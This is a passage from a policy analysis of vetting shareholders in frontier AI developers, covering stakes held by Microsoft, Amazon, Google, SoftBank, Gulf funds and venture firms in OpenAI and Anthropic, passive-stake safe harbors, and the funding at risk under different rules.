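The Microsoft figure is an estimate based on the 27% that Microsoft held after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, adjusted for the shares issued in the March funding round. It excludes what Microsoft bought in that round, an amount neither company has disclosed, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026).

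The Amazon and Google percentages come from an amended prospectus, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon could own 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares, but it has declined to waive a contractual cap on its stake. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* gives the cap as 12%, which appears to conflict with Amazon's 14.7% holding. The contract may measure the cap against the fully diluted share count, of which Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are about 10.6%. Google's cap is 14.99%.

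Class N shares turn into voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer (Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026)). An unaffiliated buyer of Amazon's whole block would have about 10.3% of Anthropic's votes and would need approval, even though Amazon has no votes.

As worded, the example rule applies to acquisitions, so it would not affect existing stakes until the holder bought more. Microsoft, SoftBank, Amazon and Google all bought more in 2026.

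Whether the example rule would cover Amazon and Google depends on how it treats information. Amazon built its Rainier data center campus for training and running Anthropic's models, so it very likely learns technical facts that outsiders don't know. But it learns them through its supply contract, and the rule refers to access that comes with the stake itself. Read literally, the rule would leave out Amazon, Google and probably Nvidia. Legislators who wanted to include them would have to count any technical information an investor receives, by whatever route.

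### Cloud and chip firms

Suppliers invest largely to win and keep customers. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and must pay any shortfall. The shares have also been very profitable. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Nolan (2026) in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*.

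These companies would easily pass most of a fit-and-proper test, because they are listed, their accounts are public, and nobody doubts where their money comes from. Conflicts of interest would be harder. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop competing models. An examiner would want to read the supply contracts and ask what each company could do to a developer that displeased it.

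Suppliers that refused to apply for vetting would not lose their existing orders. Anthropic can cancel its Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach, and declining to buy more shares is presumably not one. So the idea that suppliers must accept vetting to keep their customers is weaker than it looks.

Developers have tied future orders to investment, so a supplier that stopped investing would leave such deals to its rivals. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. In March, alongside its OpenAI investment, Amazon's cloud arm became the only outside cloud provider for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents.

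Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic on terms that give them no votes and limit how much they can own. They probably wouldn't mind a review of how much influence their shares give them.

In 2024 and 2025, the UK's competition authority looked into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It opened no in-depth investigation, and all three companies have since invested more. This is a mild test of whether vetting would deter them, since the authority considered only competition and imposed no conditions.

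Conditions on approval could change Microsoft's response. Under the terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It can also use confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. If an authority required Microsoft to give up the research rights in exchange for approval, Microsoft would lose much of what it got out of the partnership. It would probably keep the rights and stop buying shares. OpenAI would then lose Microsoft's new money, which was at most about $9 billion in March, but Microsoft would keep its 23% stake.

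A chip maker barred from technical information might react the same way. Investors in this class would most likely apply for approval and invest, while contesting limits on their access to information.

### SoftBank

SoftBank has bet more on a single developer than any other investor has. Its chairman, Masayoshi Son, told an audience in Tokyo in November that he had passed up a chance to invest in Anthropic because SoftBank was already investing in OpenAI. In August, 17 subsidiaries of SoftBank's energy business signed 20-year leases to provide an OpenAI affiliate with about 8 gigawatts of planned computing capacity. Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026) reports both the remark and the leases.

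An examiner would spend most of its time on how SoftBank pays for its investment in OpenAI. In March, five banks agreed to lend SoftBank up to $40 billion without collateral for one year, to cover it until it found longer-term funding (SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026)). SoftBank borrowed $30 billion of that and had repaid it by mid-September. It funded its last $10 billion payment to OpenAI, in October, with foreign bonds instead. In the quarter to September it raised a company record of $56.5 billion, partly to refinance earlier borrowing.

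| Source of SoftBank's money, July to September 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Term loan | 11.9 |
| Foreign-currency bonds | 11.1 |
| Loan linked to the value of its OpenAI shares | 10.0 |
| Advance payments against Intel shares | 7.4 |
| Japanese bonds | 6.9 |
| Extra borrowing against shares in Arm, the chip designer | 5.0 |
| Borrowing by its Vision Fund 2 | 4.2 |
| **Total** | **56.5** |

SoftBank's source of funds would be simple to establish, since its bridge lenders are JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and three large Japanese banks. Its financial soundness would be harder to judge. By its own measure, SoftBank's debt was 15.9% of the value of its holdings at the end of September, well below the 25% limit it sets for normal times. But its shares fell 14.5% on November 20, and the rating agency S&P had warned in January that the pace of investment was straining its credit.

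SoftBank has not pledged its OpenAI shares as collateral for the $10 billion loan linked to OpenAI, so the lenders can't seize them. But if the shares lose much of their value, SoftBank may have to put up cash or repay early. A fall in OpenAI's value could therefore leave SoftBank, its largest financial backer, short of cash just when OpenAI most needed new money.

Bank supervisors would treat SoftBank's heavy borrowing as a serious defect, because they expect a bank's owner to support the bank. The example rule doesn't require an owner to support the developer, so an authority would have less reason to refuse SoftBank over its debt. It might reasonably ask SoftBank not to pledge its OpenAI shares as collateral, because a default could transfer 13% of OpenAI to a lender nobody had vetted.

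Delay would have cost SoftBank little. It borrowed the $10 billion for its July payment on the day it paid OpenAI, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), so a review would not have left it holding idle cash for that payment. The delay would have affected OpenAI more. SoftBank signed on February 27 and was to pay $10 billion each on April 1, July 1 and October 1. If it had applied on signing, a 60-day review would have delayed the first payment by four weeks. A 180-day review would have ended on August 26, delaying the first two payments, which totaled $20 billion.

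SoftBank also has a record of accepting government conditions. When it bought the US phone company Sprint in 2013, it signed a national security agreement that let the government approve one of Sprint's directors. More recently, it waited for two attorneys general to settle OpenAI's restructuring. It would very probably apply for approval under a vetting law. The larger risk to its money is that its lenders lose confidence, which could happen with or without such a law.

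### Sovereign wealth funds

The example rule would cover few of the stakes held by state funds, the investors people most often have in mind when they talk about vetting. Singapore's GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, according to Bloomberg figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Even if that stake has tripled in value, it would be little more than 1% of the company. The sums that Temasek and MGX invested in OpenAI in March are undisclosed, and press accounts of their investments mention no board seats.

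GIC and Temasek mostly behave like other large investors seeking a return, while the Gulf states also want a place in the industry. Gulf sovereign funds put $66 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to eWeek figures cited in ServerNews' *OpenAI готовит крупнейший в своей истории раунд финансирования на $50 млрд* (2026). OpenAI is developing a 5-gigawatt data center cluster in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati company backed by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state funds.

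OpenAI's autumn round shows how the two aims can combine. In October, Emirati funds including MGX discussed investing up to $10 billion as a syndicate (a group that invests together). Exame's *OpenAI negocia até US$ 30 bilhões com investidores dos Emirados* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that Emirati investors and Coatue would lead the round. One of CNBC's sources added that OpenAI was also negotiating for more computing capacity in the Emirates. An Emirati syndicate did join, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, and Reuters' sources named MGX as one of the investors (CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*). Nobody has disclosed how much the Emiratis invested or whether the computing deal went through. A later CNBC report put the whole round at $15 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's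 *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, so the full $10 billion would have been two thirds of it.

The example rule would not cover this arrangement, because the stake is too small and a promise to rent data centers in the investor's country is not a board seat, a veto or a right to information. The arrangement could still give the investor's government considerable influence over the developer.

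If a rule did cover the Emirati stake, tracing the source of funds would take more work than it first appears. MGX raised nearly $50 billion earlier in 2026 to speed up its AI spending, The Business Times reported. An examiner would want to know who provided that money and the name of every syndicate member, and might ask whether MGX's managers or the government decide how the fund uses its rights.

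State funds are used to questions about ownership, since investors from the Emirates and Singapore regularly file with CFIUS. They also know how to avoid such questions. For example, when the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority put $7.5 billion into Citigroup in November 2007, it agreed to keep its stake below 5% and to take no board seat. The example rule would most likely lead state funds to take more small stakes without board seats. A low threshold for state investors might drive some away, particularly those whose governments treat information about their holdings as secret.

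Saudi investors would probably behave similarly. Humain's $3 billion investment made it a significant minority shareholder in xAI, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). But that is less than 10% of any company worth more than $30 billion, and Humain's stake was due to convert into shares of the much larger SpaceX.

### Anthropic's dealings with Gulf money

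Anthropic has already screened Gulf investors on its own initiative, and it loosened its rules as it needed more money. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake of nearly 8% in the company in March 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds but did not object to Mubadala. An investor linked to Mubadala then bought the largest part of the stake for about $500 million.

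The refusal cost Anthropic nothing. FTX was selling shares that already existed, so the proceeds went to its creditors, and other buyers were available.

In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, but argued that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He wanted purely financial investment that gave the investors no leverage. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round two months later, and MGX joined its $30 billion round in February 2026.

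Amodei's argument is the clearest statement from any developer that it could not easily replace a class of investor. He made it when Anthropic was raising $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. Anthropic would find it hard to make the same case after its November 2026 listing, in which investors ordered several times the shares on offer. OpenAI, which is still private, could make it more easily.

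The Gulf funds have already accepted terms that Anthropic set to limit their influence. A public authority could ask them for the same terms, but it would also want documents that a private company may never have requested.

### Venture capital and hedge funds

Venture capital firms invest early and often want a board seat so they can monitor their investment and influence the company. Hedge funds such as Coatue usually invest later and want a return. Anthropic's prospectus does not name shareholders below 5% unless they are selling, so the figures below come from Asianet Newsable's compilation of press reports.

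| Investor | Reported investment in Anthropic | Reported value of stake |
|---|---|---|
| ICONIQ Capital | $6B | $17B |
| Menlo Ventures | $1B | $14B |
| Coatue Management | $4.75B | – |
| Sequoia Capital | $3B | – |
| Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks | $2B each | – |
| Spark Capital | $0.8B | $7B |

None of these stakes reaches 2% of Anthropic. Only Spark Capital would need approval under the example rule, because it has a board seat. ICONIQ's stake is worth more than twice as much, but ICONIQ has no reported board seat and would not need approval without one.

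These firms would mainly have to disclose their own backers, who include pension funds, university endowments and sometimes foreign governments. Many of the firms have promised those backers confidentiality. Large American firms already report to the Securities and Exchange Commission as investment advisers, which gives them some practice with regulators, but the commission does not decide whether they may buy a particular stake.

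Spark would hardly give up its position over an application, since even a $1 million application would cost only about 0.01% of its $7 billion stake. The cost would weigh more on small funds, but they would mostly keep the investment and do without the seat. Hedge funds that need to move quickly would dislike a delay of several months more than the paperwork, but the example rule would rarely apply to them.

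### Mutual funds and public shareholders

Mutual fund managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price invest for savers and want returns and, eventually, shares they can sell. They seldom want a board seat, which would restrict their trading. Since they are already regulated and publish their holdings, they would have little new to disclose.

The only real difficulty with asset managers is how to add up their stakes. The investors in OpenAI's March round included accounts that T. Rowe Price advises (The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*). The clients own those shares, but the manager may cast the votes. Index funds raise the same question on a larger scale. Hindustan Times expects Anthropic to join indexes such as the Nasdaq 100 quickly, and every fund that tracks one of those indexes would then have to buy its shares. If one manager's funds together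 came to own 10% of the Class A shares, the manager would control about 5% of Anthropic's votes and would still be exempt under the example rule. Under the American bank presumption, which looks at each class separately, the manager could be covered even though it never chose to invest in Anthropic.

The rule would not affect ordinary public shareholders, because none of them will spend the $123 billion it would take to fall under it. These shareholders supplied most of the money in Anthropic's November sale.

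### Special-purpose vehicles

Private investors who can't buy a developer's shares directly often buy into a vehicle that holds some. During Anthropic's listing, holders of older stakes were marketing them through such vehicles, according to Hindustan Times. SmartAsset describes the pre-listing market in such interests as limited and opaque, with company restrictions on transfers and some uncertainty about what buyers own.

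Investors who buy through investment vehicles are the most likely to refuse an examination. They may have chosen a vehicle because it keeps their names off the share register, and the vehicle's manager may know only the name of another vehicle that invested in it.

Yet the example rule would rarely require these vehicles to identify their owners, because their stakes are too small. A vehicle with $100 million in OpenAI owns less than 0.01% of it. The rule would add up the stakes of several vehicles only if they acted together, as the FDIC presumes some allied bank investors do. It would therefore not drive this money away, but it would not reveal who is behind it either. A rule that required every shareholder to identify its owners would reveal who is behind the money but would also drive it away.

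The amount of money that would put at risk is unknown. OpenAI raised just over $3 billion from individuals in March through banks, which already had to check their customers' identities. The more obscure vehicles mostly trade existing shares, so their departure would lower the price sellers receive without taking money directly from the developer.

### How much of OpenAI's March round was at risk

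The March round is the hardest test for vetting, because Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank pledged $110 billion of the $122 billion. Individuals added just over $3 billion. The sums from Microsoft, MGX, Temasek, Andreessen Horowitz, BlackRock's funds and the other institutions are undisclosed, but together they can't have exceeded

$122B − $110B − $3B = $9B

How much money a rule would have covered depends on its scope. A rule covering only holders above 10% would have required approval for SoftBank's $30 billion and whatever Microsoft paid. A rule for all strategic and state-linked investors would have added Amazon, Nvidia, MGX and Temasek. A rule for anyone holding more than 1% of OpenAI, or $8.5 billion of shares, would have covered Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and Microsoft, and perhaps some early backers whose stakes have grown.

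The table applies three withdrawal rates to each version. Each range runs from the disclosed amounts alone to the disclosed amounts plus the full $9 billion.

| Who needs approval | Money covered | Loss if none leave | Loss if 25% leaves | Loss if all leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holders above 10% | $30–39B | 0 | $7.5–10B | $30–39B |
| Strategic and state-linked investors | $110–119B | 0 | $27.5–30B | $110–119B |
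| Everyone above 1% | $110–119B | 0 | $27.5–30B | $110–119B |

The two broader rules cover almost the same money, because Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supply most of what each one covers. If Amazon never pays its conditional $35 billion, those rules would have covered $75 billion to $84 billion of an $87 billion round.

The 25% column is an average, and the real outcome would have been far more uneven, because each of the three companies would have either stayed or left entirely. If each had a 25% chance of leaving, independently of the others, there would have been a 42% chance (0.75³) that the round kept all $110 billion, a 58% chance that it lost at least $30 billion, and about a 30% chance that it lost at least $50 billion.

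A 25% chance seems much too high for Amazon, Nvidia or SoftBank, judging by their behavior elsewhere. A rough alternative is the share of transactions fully reviewed by CFIUS in 2025 that failed because of its concerns, about 5.8%. That rate gives an expected loss of $1.7 billion on SoftBank's $30 billion, or 1.4% of the round, and $6.4 billion on all $110 billion, or about 5%. It leaves out investors who never file, but these three had strong reasons to be in the round.

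The example rule falls somewhere between the narrow and broad versions. It would certainly have covered Microsoft, and SoftBank too if its preferred shares carry voting rights. It might also have covered the $80 billion from Amazon and Nvidia, depending on what technical information came with their shares, but the published terms don't make that clear.

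## Whether exempting passive stakes would preserve the funding

The fourth premise of the funding objection is that developers could not replace lost money or restructure the investment to make it exempt. Restructuring would keep the investor but change the terms, for example by issuing non-voting shares with no board seat. The example rule already allows this, because it applies only when a stake has at least 10% of the votes or carries one of the listed rights. A law could make this clearer with a safe harbor, which would exempt a defined kind of investment from approval.

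Legislators would first have to define a passive stake. Having few votes is part of the definition, but a shareholder can influence a company in several other ways.

### The parts of a passive stake

- Votes elect directors and decide mergers and changes to the company's charter.
- A board seat lets the investor's representative join in decisions and read confidential papers. An observer reads the papers but doesn't vote.
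- A veto lets an investor block a decision, such as a merger or a new share sale, however small its stake.
- Information rights can cover anything from quarterly accounts to the way a developer trains its models.
- Commercial contracts can make the developer depend on the investor for something other than money, usually computing.
- Freedom to sell gives a large holder a threat, because dumping its shares would hurt a developer that is about to raise money. Some non-voting shares also gain votes when their owner sells them, so a sale can create a voting shareholder whom nobody has examined.

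An authority can check votes, seats and vetoes by reading the charter and the shareholder agreements. Other forms of influence are harder to check, because technical information can pass between engineers in a meeting, and Anthropic blacked out the most sensitive terms of the supply contracts it published. A safe harbor based only on votes, seats and vetoes would be quick to apply, but it would miss most of the influence that suppliers have.

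### Where existing rules draw the line

In 2020 the Federal Reserve replaced much of its case-by-case judgment about who controls a bank with a published schedule. The schedule builds on the 2008 statement, and its main idea is that the more votes an investor holds, the fewer other ties to the bank it is allowed.

| Investor's share of any class of voting shares | Directors it may choose | Its business with the bank, as a share of the bank's yearly revenue or expenses |
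|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Fewer than half | No limit |
| 5% to under 10% | Fewer than a quarter | Under 10% |
| 10% to under 15% | Fewer than a quarter | Under 5%, on market terms |
| 15% to under 25% | Fewer than a quarter, and not the chair | Under 2%, on market terms |
| 25% or more | Counts as control | Counts as control |

The Federal Reserve presumes that an investor who exceeds any limit in its row controls the bank, though the investor can argue otherwise. A software company that holds 12% of a bank's votes and receives 6% of the bank's yearly expenses exceeds the 5% limit. If it sold down to 9% of the votes, the limit would rise to 10% and the presumption would no longer apply. An investor with 5% or more of the votes also can't have contract rights that significantly restrict the bank's decisions. Holding a third of the bank's total equity creates a presumption of control even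 if most of the shares have no votes.

Whether CFIUS can review a foreign stake depends more on the rights it carries than on its size. The committee can review a stake of any size in an American company that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data if the stake brings a board or observer seat, access to material non-public technical information, or a part in substantive decisions about the technology. Frontier developers are very likely among these companies. CFIUS can't review a foreign investment that brings neither control nor any of these rights, and it doesn't treat a holding of 10% or less as control if the investor holds it solely as a passive investment.

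A separate exemption lets foreigners, including foreign states, put money into an American venture fund, and even sit on its advisory committee, without bringing the fund's purchases under review. It applies only if an American manager has exclusive charge of the fund, the foreign investor can't control the fund or its investment decisions, and the investor gets no technical information.

The Treasury's Known Investor pilot program is meant to speed up reviews, not to let investors avoid them, so it can also help those who want a board seat and can't claim to be passive.

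American merger law requires buyers of large stakes to notify the antitrust agencies, but Congress exempted purchases of up to 10% of a company's voting shares if the buyer makes them solely for investment. The agencies take "solely for investment" to mean that the buyer has no intention of taking part in the company's basic business decisions. Nominating a director or competing with the company is inconsistent with that. Intentions are hard to check in advance, so disputes tend to come after the purchase. The hedge fund ValueAct paid $11 million in 2016 to settle a claim that it had relied on the exemption while planning to influence a merger between Halliburton and Baker Hughes.

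Google's stake in Anthropic would get different results under these tests. Merger notification counts only voting securities, and Google's shares have no votes. If they did, Google could not claim the exemption even for a 1% stake, because its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's. Under the bank schedule, the result depends on what happens to the shares when Google sells them.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

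The best evidence about investment without control comes from Anthropic's listing. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public buyers, founders and other investors | One per share, but together only 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic investors | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
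| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

The founders vote their one share as a group. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, four of the seven can decide any ordinary question, and a founder keeps a say until he or she has given up 98% of the stock held at the listing. Financial Express lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven. If each kept just over 2% of those shares, they would together own about 0.3% of the company and still control a majority of the general vote.

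According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the Class F share follows the split among the Class A votes if most founders can't agree. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days.

An investor with a tenth of Class A ordinarily has about 5% of the general vote, half the level at which the example rule requires approval. In a founder deadlock, or after the founder share lapses, it would have 10% without buying more shares. The example rule would miss this change because it applies to acquisitions. American bank law avoids the problem by measuring each class of voting shares separately.

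The trust's five seats, one of which was vacant in October, are for financially disinterested people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If the founders leave, the board would split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Even then, public shareholders could replace only some of the directors in any one year.

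Shareholder lists don't always show who casts the votes. Rijo found that two charitable shareholders have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei. A passivity test that counts shares but overlooks such proxies would attribute votes to the wrong party.

#### When non-voting shares gain votes

Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a supplier can sell at the price of a voting share and loses little by holding non-voting shares until then.

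The difficulty for a vetting authority is the sale of a large block of shares. The Federal Reserve treats convertible shares as already converted unless they can gain votes only after certain kinds of sale. Those include public offerings and sales in which no buyer receives 2% or more of a voting class. According to the prospectus cover, Class N shares can convert after a sale to a single buyer, although Financial Express adds that specified conditions apply.

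If an authority counted Google's 1.77 billion shares in this way, they would come to

1.77 / (7.4 + 1.77) = 19.3% of Class A

The bank schedule would then limit Google's business with Anthropic to 2% of revenue or expenses, far less than Google actually sells to it. If the same shares could convert to voting stock only after being sold to scattered buyers, Google would have no votes, and the schedule would not limit its contracts. Whether a $10 billion purchase needed approval could therefore depend on one clause in the charter.

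A safe harbor must also allow for the votes that the law gives to non-voting shares. Delaware lets holders of a class vote on charter changes that would harm their rights. Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon holds 33.9% of Class N and Google holds 31.6%. Together they could block such a change. If that power counted as a veto, hardly any non-voting share could qualify as passive. The Federal Reserve accepts narrow, defensive votes of this kind.

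### Money that came without control

Anthropic received $117.6 billion in November 2026, and none of the reported terms of the sale gave a buyer a board seat or a veto. Public buyers paid $91.6 billion of it for shares whose holders, according to the prospectus, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Seven chip and cloud firms paid the other $26.0 billion for Class N shares, and neither they nor the public buyers were seeking votes.

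Other companies have found buyers on similar terms. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's count that 41% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies that listed with more than one class since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That doesn't mean weak voting rights raise returns, since investors may accept them from the companies with the best prospects, which can insist on such terms.

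Votes are worth almost nothing to investors at Anthropic, so the equal price of the two classes is weak evidence about other companies. Google's $10 billion would have bought about 1.6% of Class A and 0.8% of the general vote, compared with the founders' 50.1% majority. Google gave up very little by forgoing that vote, and it would regain the vote's value on resale. In a company without a controlling founder group, a large investor might want a discount for non-voting shares, particularly if they never converted.

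The price was also low. Anthropic's shares traded at $111.50 during their first day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. At that price, the seven firms had a paper gain of

313.25 million shares × ($111.50 − $83) = $8.9 billion

They could not collect it at once, because Anthropic did not register their shares for public resale. But investors are more willing to give up votes when they are offered a bargain, so the sale is weaker evidence of what they would accept at full price.

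Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the Nasdaq 100 fell 4.4% over the week before Anthropic's listing, which makes the demand more impressive. They also describe it as the first listing by a frontier AI lab, and the scarcity of such shares may have helped in a way that it won't for later sellers. OpenAI was cutting its own target in the same month.

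#### What OpenAI would have to change

OpenAI's large investors hold a mixture of shares and contract rights, so recasting their stakes would be less simple. Suppose every OpenAI share carried one vote and a safe harbor required SoftBank's whole holding of about 13% to have less than 10% of the votes. SoftBank would have to swap *x* percentage points of the company into non-voting shares. The swap also reduces the number of voting shares outstanding, so

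(13 − *x*) / (100 − *x*) < 10%

which gives *x* > 3.3. At the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, those shares are worth about $42 billion. OpenAI would need a new share class and its existing shareholders' consent, but SoftBank would not have to give up any of its claim on profits.

By the same calculation, Microsoft would have to swap 14.4 points of its stake of about 23%, but its access to confidential research would still disqualify it under any safe harbor that bars access to technical information. OpenAI could easily change Microsoft's voting rights, but it could not change the research rights without taking away something Microsoft wanted from the partnership.

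The fourth premise is weak for investors who want only a return and stronger for those who invested to get access. SoftBank appears to belong in the first group and Microsoft in the second. Amazon and Nvidia are hard to place because the published terms of their OpenAI investments don't make clear what information comes with the shares.

### Influence through contracts

The main objection to exempting passive stakes is that a supplier can influence a developer without any votes. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangements with an earlier example, Microsoft's 1997 rescue of Apple. Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting Apple shares, and it got what it wanted through a contract in the same deal, which made Internet Explorer the default browser on Apple's computers.

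*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, using information the commission ordered the companies to provide. The cloud firms had acquired large equity stakes and rights to share in the developers' revenue, and some also had consultation, control or exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services, and the partners could obtain sensitive technical and business information.

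The staff identified three possible harms. The partnerships could limit other developers' access to computing and engineers, make it more expensive for the partnered developers to switch suppliers, and give the cloud firms information that their rivals lack. The staff did not conclude that any partnership broke the law. Most of the influence they described came from contracts that could exist even if the cloud firms held no shares.

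Anthropic acknowledges much of this. Its prospectus describes its cloud partners as investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once, and warns that they might put their own computing needs first. It must make minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. These sales let the cloud firms see its prices and commercial terms.

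Promised money can also give an investor influence over a developer. If the money depends on targets, as some of what Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic does, a developer that is short of a target has reason to stay on good terms with whoever can waive it.

An ownership cap offers little protection if the investor can waive it. Amazon can waive the 12% cap on its Anthropic stake, though it has declined to do so. A safe harbor based on a cap would need a cap that only the authority could lift.

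#### Eight reviews, few findings of control

Between late 2023 and August 2026, competition authorities reviewed eight transactions connecting AI developers with large technology companies and found nearly all of them outside merger law, according to *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026). Authorities in the UK, Germany and Brazil each reached this conclusion in at least one case. The UK authority did accept jurisdiction over Microsoft's deal with the developer Inflection, and cleared it. Brazil used a discretionary power to review the same deal.

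Under the UK's reasoning on Microsoft and OpenAI, an investor can have a lot of influence over a developer without controlling it. The competition authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of "material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy through its investment, informal access to governance, exclusive supply of computing, and exclusive license to OpenAI's technology. But it decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had found new investors, a bank credit line and other suppliers. Microsoft had also given up exclusive supply in exchange for the first chance to provide new capacity (a right of first refusal).

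Vaithyanathan argues that OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft never went away but turned into a disclosed stake of about 27% and a new set of contract rights. Her account also supports a more hopeful reading, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, so its hold over OpenAI's computing weakened as OpenAI found alternatives. A developer with several competing suppliers may be able to limit its dependence without any vetting law.

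The eight reviews do not show that the partnerships are harmless, because merger authorities mostly asked whether one company had gained control of another. A vetting authority could ask a broader question. If a law had used the UK's material influence test as its trigger, Microsoft would have needed approval for its OpenAI stake regardless of its voting rights.

### What it costs to count contracts

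Legislators could answer the objection by refusing the safe harbor to investors with large supply contracts. The bank schedule already treats business ties as a form of influence, so the idea is workable. Vaithyanathan warns that a test broad enough to catch scattered influence will also catch ordinary investment. The effect on funding would depend on the round.

| Round | Total | Exempt if only votes and rights count | Exempt if any supply contract disqualifies |
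|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122B | $83–92B | $3–12B |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65B | Up to $65B | Under $50B |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $117.6B | $117.6B | $91.6B |

The OpenAI row is based on the assumptions that SoftBank's and Microsoft's votes follow their shares, that Amazon and Nvidia get no technical information with their shares, and that SoftBank's data-center business makes it a supplier. Anthropic would have kept at least 78% of its November money outside the approval process under either test, while OpenAI would have kept at most about a tenth of its money outside it under the stricter test.

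Investors whose money loses the exemption can still apply. CFIUS's concerns ended 5.8% of the cases it fully reviewed in 2025. If the same share of the money that lost the exemption had failed to arrive, Anthropic would have received $1.5 billion less in November. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the sale and could have waited for the rest of that money. OpenAI would have had to wait for most of its round.

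A threshold would reduce the amount of money covered. The next table shows the loosest bank limit, 10% of yearly expenses, applied to Anthropic. Its operating costs were $17.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $70 billion a year at that pace.

| Supplier | Minimum or expected payments | Per year | Share of costs | Bought in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $125B over five years | $25B | 36% | $1B |
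| Google | $121.3B, April 2026 to July 2033 | $17B | 24% | $10B |
| Amazon | $110B, May 2026 to April 2036 | $11B | 16% | None |
| Microsoft | At least $47B to June 2033 | About $7B | About 10% | $1B |

The yearly figures spread each contract's value evenly over its term, but actual payments will be uneven. On this basis, Google, Broadcom and possibly Microsoft would have needed approval in November for $11 billion to $12 billion, about a tenth of what Anthropic raised. The other 90% would have been exempt, compared with 78% if any contract disqualifies an investor.

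Anthropic seems to rent most of its Nvidia chips through cloud companies, so a threshold based on direct payments would probably exempt Nvidia's $10 billion investment. An authority could count chips that reach the developer indirectly, but it would then need information from the cloud companies too.

A deeper weakness of vetting shareholders is that a supplier can have influence without owning many shares. Broadcom's $1 billion purchase bought less than 0.1% of Anthropic, but its lease is one of Anthropic's largest commitments, and it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent. If buying shares triggered a review, Broadcom could skip the purchase, keep the lease and the notes, and have almost as much influence. Vetting shareholders would cover only Anthropic's computing contracts with investors, and only when those investors want more shares.

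Supporters of a contract test can reply that a share purchase is still a good time to examine a supplier, because the authority can attach conditions to something the supplier wants. This works best when the supplier wants the shares badly. For other suppliers, a law aimed directly at large computing contracts would be more effective and would put less equity funding at risk.

### Three cases

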